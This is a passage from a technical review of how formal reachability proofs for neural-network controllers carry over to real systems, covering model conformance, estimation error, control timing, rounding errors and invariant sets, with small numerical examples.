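A third experiment used the equations of motion from the navigation task. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and verification then succeeded. Simulated trajectories almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the repair removed a rare fault or only worked around a loose enclosure, so the need for a repair does not prove that a controller was unsafe.

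The method has been demonstrated only on systems with few state variables. Ordinary neural networks have no policy cells with fixed commands, so the repair would not apply to them directly.

### The price in performance

Penalising the size of the command set favours controllers that react weakly. In the extreme case, a network that always gives the same command has a command set of zero size. If the controller in the two-neuron example always returned zero, nothing would push the state back, and the disturbance would widen the reachable set by 0.1 on each side at every step. Shrinking the command set can make the closed loop less safe, so the rest of the loss has to reward useful reactions.

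Wendl and colleagues found that penalising only the command set gave the best guarantees under large perturbations but could do worse than standard training under small ones or none. On the simpler quadrotor, the resulting controller climbed more slowly and reached the goal later. Shifting some of the penalty to the critic recovered much of the lost performance while keeping most of the robustness. Increasing the penalty slightly reduced the guaranteed reward without perturbations but increased it under large ones. Very strong penalties slowed learning or prevented it from reaching a good controller.

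The unicycle experiment with strong and weak volume penalties suggests that a controller can be made easier to verify while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty mostly tightened the bounds. However, the experiment covers only one task, and its comparison of behaviour relies on sampled trajectories.

In the cruise control experiment, repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Because the original controllers were unsafe, this shows that fixing a bad controller can improve its performance, but not how much performance a good controller might lose if it were made easier to verify.

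## What a proof about the model says about the real system

A "verified" verdict is a theorem about equations. It carries over to a physical robot or car only if five premises are true:

1. The plant model and its disturbance set allow everything the real plant can do.
2. The network receives the true state.
3. The real controller reads the state and changes its commands at the times the model assumes.
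4. Rounding and programming errors affect neither the proof nor the commands.
5. The system cannot become unsafe after the deadline.

If a premise is false, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is. The benchmarks in the 2026 competition consist only of equations and networks, so they cannot test most of these premises.

### Does the disturbance set cover the real plant?

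No equation describes a real plant exactly, because friction varies, parts wear and loads change. Engineers can account for the difference by enlarging the disturbance set W. If W is too small, the real plant can behave in ways the proof doesn't cover, but making W too large leaves the enclosures too loose to prove anything.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) uses a requirement called reachset conformance. A model meets it if, for every test case (a starting state and a sequence of inputs) and every time step, the model's reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. If a conformant model's reachable set contains no unsafe output, the real system cannot produce one either.

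*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) tests the model of a physical robot against recorded runs rather than every output the robot could produce. Each measurement must lie in the reachable set computed for the same starting state and inputs. Lützow and Althoff fit W to such recordings. They choose the directions of its generators in advance, then scale the generators to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing all measurements. If the plant's equations are known, finding the scaling factors is a linear program.

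Suppose the model is x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with w between -b and b, and a recorded run goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to -0.1. The model's reachable set has radius b after one step and 1.5b after two, so with b = 0.1 the sets contain both measurements. But the model cannot reproduce the run, because moving from 0.1 to -0.1 requires w = -0.15.

Trace conformance is stricter because it requires the model to reproduce every output sequence, which here means b = 0.15. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares both relations with simulation conformance, which also requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that the outputs avoid an unsafe region. Requirements about the order of events, such as visiting one place before another, generally need trace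 conformance.

With a learned controller in the loop, the order of the states also determines the later commands. A cautious choice is to make the disturbance set W contain every one-step residual, the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one. If W covers the residuals for all states and commands, every real trajectory is also a trajectory of the model, whichever network is the controller. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) computes such residuals when it identifies disturbance sets for a cart pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor.

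The choice of reachability algorithm matters too. The sets computed by a loose algorithm might contain all the measurements with b = 0.08 only because the algorithm adds 0.02 to the radius at each step. With the same b, a tighter algorithm would compute sets that miss some of them. Lützow and Althoff therefore require verification to use the same algorithm as identification, or a looser one.

### What recorded runs can support

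Lützow and Althoff state that a finite number of measurements can confirm conformance for those measurements but cannot prove it in general. Unrecorded runs remain unchecked, just as simulation leaves some starting states untested.

Statistics can narrow this gap. Suppose engineers record 999 independent runs and make W just large enough to cover the largest residual. If the next run happens under the same conditions, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest residual. The chance that the new run has a residual outside W is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, whatever distribution the residuals follow.

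Lützow and colleagues derive distribution-free guarantees for disturbance sets with many adjustable generators. They tested their method on two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot. The method's models, with sets of similar or smaller size, covered new behaviour more reliably than those from two simpler methods.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) covers the case where the plant model is itself a neural network trained on data. It estimates the model's prediction errors with conformal prediction and includes them in the reachability analysis. This shows that the system stays safe over a limited period with a chosen level of confidence, which is weaker than a guarantee for every disturbance.

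These guarantees no longer apply if conditions change, for example if a road freezes or a mechanic replaces a motor. A program can monitor the residuals during operation and switch to a cautious backup controller when a residual falls outside W, but the switch may come too late to prevent an accident.

Engineers can also update W when they change the design. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) enlarge W immediately after a change and recalibrate it once new measurements are available. They also prove that connecting reachset-conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives another reachset-conformant model. For a machine with five parts that each come in four versions, engineers can therefore analyse 20 parts instead of 1,024 complete machines. The paper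 demonstrates the approach on a car-brake test bench, with statistical guarantees.

### Reachable sets without a known model

Data-driven reachability computes reachable sets from measurements without first choosing a single model. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Multiplication*, consider plants of the form

x⁺ = Φx + Γu + w

where the matrices Φ and Γ are unknown. The method finds all pairs of matrices that could have produced the recorded data with noise from a known set, and propagates the states through all of them.

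For example, suppose x⁺ = φx + w, where φ is unknown but has a true value of 0.5, and the noise w is between -0.1 and 0.1. If the state moves from 1 to 0.53, φ must lie between 0.43 and 0.63. A move from 2 to 0.96 lowers the upper limit to 0.53, and a move from -2 to -1.06 raises the lower limit to 0.48. The set reachable from [-1, 1] in one step therefore has a radius of at most 0.53 + 0.1 = 0.63, while its true radius is 0.6.

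The guarantee depends on the noise bound. If the engineers wrongly assumed a bound of 0.03, the move from 2 to 0.96 would put φ between 0.465 and 0.495, which excludes the true value. The move from 1 to 0.53 would put φ between 0.50 and 0.56. These intervals do not overlap, so the two measurements together would reveal the mistake. With only the first measurement, the method would return a reachable set that is too small and give no warning.

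The data must also be varied enough. Zhang and colleagues require the matrix of recorded states and inputs to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Data from normal operation may not meet this requirement. For instance, if the controller always issued the command u = -0.5x, nobody could separate the command's effect from that of the state x.

Multiplying an uncertain matrix by an uncertain state gives products of factors, which ordinary zonotopes can only enclose loosely. The 2025 method represents these products exactly with constrained polynomial zonotopes, so it can also preserve the shape of a nonconvex set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to plants with polynomial equations and to nonconvex noise sets. As in the example, new measurements can shrink the set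 of possible models while the system runs.

"Exact" refers only to the set operations. The computed sets still contain the states reachable under every model that fits the data, so they are usually larger than the true reachable set. Both papers take the control inputs from a given set. With a learned controller, a tool would also have to preserve the connection between states and control inputs.

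### Does the network see the true state?

The benchmark networks receive the plant's exact state, but a real robot has to estimate its state from sensors. If the estimate is x + e, where the error e lies in a set E, the network issues the command κ(x + e). A tool can treat e as another unknown input and bound the network's output over all combinations of x and e.

In the two-neuron example, κ(x) = -0.5x, so the closed loop becomes

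x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e + w

If the error e is at most 0.2 in either direction, the reachable set's radius shrinks from 1 to 0.7 after one step and 0.55 after two, so the state still reaches the goal [-0.6, 0.6]. With errors of up to 0.4, the radius after two steps is 0.7, and the same controller can miss the goal.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) fix the controller and compute a value function for the worst combination of estimation error and disturbance. The value function identifies the states from which the controller is safe under that combination.

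For simple controllers, the method can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, a verifier computes bounds on each command that hold for all permitted errors, and the opponent may choose any command within those bounds. In the two-neuron example, if the state is 0.6 and the error is at most 0.2, the command can be anything from -0.4 to -0.2. The opponent can therefore choose any command that a real error could cause, and possibly others, so the analysis remains sound but may be too pessimistic.

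Lin and colleagues applied the method to a rover with a neural controller and to a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and a neural network estimates its heading and distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. The taxiing model suits a grid-based method because it has only three state variables. A full proof would also have to bound the grid's error.

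The main difficulty is choosing E. Lin and colleagues note that a large enough E can contain all the errors that occur in deployment, though it makes the analysis more pessimistic. But for a network that interprets camera images, nobody can list every possible image, so engineers would have to estimate E from test images. This raises the same problem as estimating W from recorded runs.

When sensors have reliable error limits, a set-based observer can provide the bound. Althoff and colleagues describe how such an observer predicts a set of possible states, then narrows it using new measurements. If the prediction is [0.2, 0.8] and a sensor accurate to within ±0.2 reads 0.9, the true state must lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

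### Does the controller act at the assumed times?

Three tools verified the single-pendulum controller with sample-and-hold, but immrax found a violation with continuous feedback. The counterexample that Sasaki and colleagues report starts from the upper corner of the initial set, and its angle has still not entered the required range of 0 to 1 radian after 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they apply to different closed loops.

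In a simpler system, holding a command between updates can help or hurt. Let x′ = u, with the controller u = -2x and a starting state of 1. With continuous feedback, x falls to 0.135 after one second. If the controller instead updates its command every 0.25 seconds and holds it in between, x halves in each period and reaches 0.0625 after one second. A requirement that x be below 0.1 at that time is therefore met with the held command but not with continuous feedback. If the controller updates only every 1.1 seconds, x changes sign and grows in magnitude by 20 per cent in each period.

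Real controllers also take time to compute each command. Suppose each command in the 0.25-second version arrives one period late, and the command is zero until the first one arrives. After one second, x is -0.25, further from zero than in either of the other cases. A proof that assumes instant computation would not cover this case.

Engineers can include the delay in the model. If each command takes effect exactly one period late, the tool can store the previous command as an extra state variable. If the delay varies within known limits, the tool can allow both the old and the new command during the uncertain interval. This makes the enclosure looser, and the proof applies to the real system only if the hardware's delay stays within those limits.

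### Can rounding or software errors invalidate the proof?

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ gives exactly 1 in standard double precision. If a tool computed a set's upper bound this way, the bound would be slightly too low, and the enclosure could miss a reachable state. Interval arithmetic prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic with Taylor models to analyse the plant. This protects against rounding errors but not programming errors. JuliaReach's outputs failed the certificate checks by Qian and Platzer described earlier, which led to the discovery of implementation errors. Hellwig and colleagues write that no zonotope reachability tool has been formally verified, and that proving such highly optimised code correct would require an impractically large effort.

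Their alternative is to check each result instead of the program that produced it. A fast numerical tool first computes a control envelope, which is a set of permitted combinations of states and commands, stored as a zonotope. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks that the envelope is safe:

1. It uses Taylor models with proven error bounds to enclose the plant's motion over one control period.
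2. It checks that the motion stays in the safe set throughout the period.
3. It checks that a permitted command is available in every state the plant can be in at the end of the period.

The last check is a zonotope containment problem, so the prover only confirms evidence that the numerical tool has found. An error in that tool can make the check fail but cannot make a false claim pass. The result is still only as trustworthy as the prover, its arithmetic procedures and the plant model.

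The certificate covers every controller whose commands stay within the envelope, but it does not prove that a particular neural network's commands do. An engineer could verify that separately, or install a filter that replaces commands outside the envelope with permitted ones.

A proof usually treats the network κ as a function of real numbers, but the robot computes it with limited precision, so rounding changes its commands. If the robot stores commands between -1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers, rounding the final command alone can change it by about 0.004. Rounding the weights and the values inside the network adds more error. If engineers can prove a bound ε on the total rounding error in a command, the tool can account for it by adding an interval from -ε to ε to each command.

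Rounding error is harder to account for when a small error can change a decision. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the system selects the advisory with the highest score. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the same advisory has the highest score throughout the current set of reachable states. If rounding can change each score by up to ε, the check must also show that this advisory's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

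### What happens after the deadline?

The cruise control proof covers only the first 5 seconds. A longer analysis would still cover only a finite time, and the enclosure may become too loose before that time is reached.

A proof for unlimited time needs a set S that the system never leaves at the sampling times, called an invariant set. The argument has four conditions:

1. The enclosure of the reachable tube up to time T contains no unsafe states.
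2. The enclosure of the reachable set at time T, when a control period begins, lies inside S.
3. From every state in S, the system is in S again one control period later.
4. During that period, it never enters an unsafe state.

The first condition covers the time up to T. The second puts the system in S at T, and the other two keep it safe for one more period and return it to S. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

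The two-neuron example can use S = [-0.6, 0.6]. The linear relaxation gives a reachable set of radius 0.590 after four steps, which lies inside S. Starting from S, it gives a set of radius 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.55 after one step, which also lies inside S. The state therefore stays in S from the fourth step onwards, even though the tool has analysed only five steps.

The argument still works if the system returns to S only after ten periods, for example, as long as it is safe throughout them. Althoff and colleagues add that reachability analysis often gives better invariant sets than the traditional method based on Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from rest.

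Finding S can still be difficult because the enclosure must fit back inside the set it started from, and disturbances and approximation errors both enlarge the enclosure. The system may also have no suitable invariant set. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, the car ahead brakes at a constant rate, so in the model's equations it would stop after about 16 seconds and then accelerate backwards. A proof covering unlimited time would first need a more realistic scenario.

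Another option is to let a simpler controller take over at time T, so that the proof about the learned controller only has to cover the time up to T. The set S then only has to be invariant under the simpler controller. For a car, S could contain the states from which a basic braking system can stop safely and remain stopped.

A proof for unlimited time also needs its other premises to remain true indefinitely. If W comes from recorded runs that lasted ten seconds, a statistical guarantee for new ten-second runs does not cover endless operation. If the chance of leaving W is at most 1 in 1,000 per run, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs could leave W in up to ten of them on average. The proof does not cover those runs, though they may still be safe.
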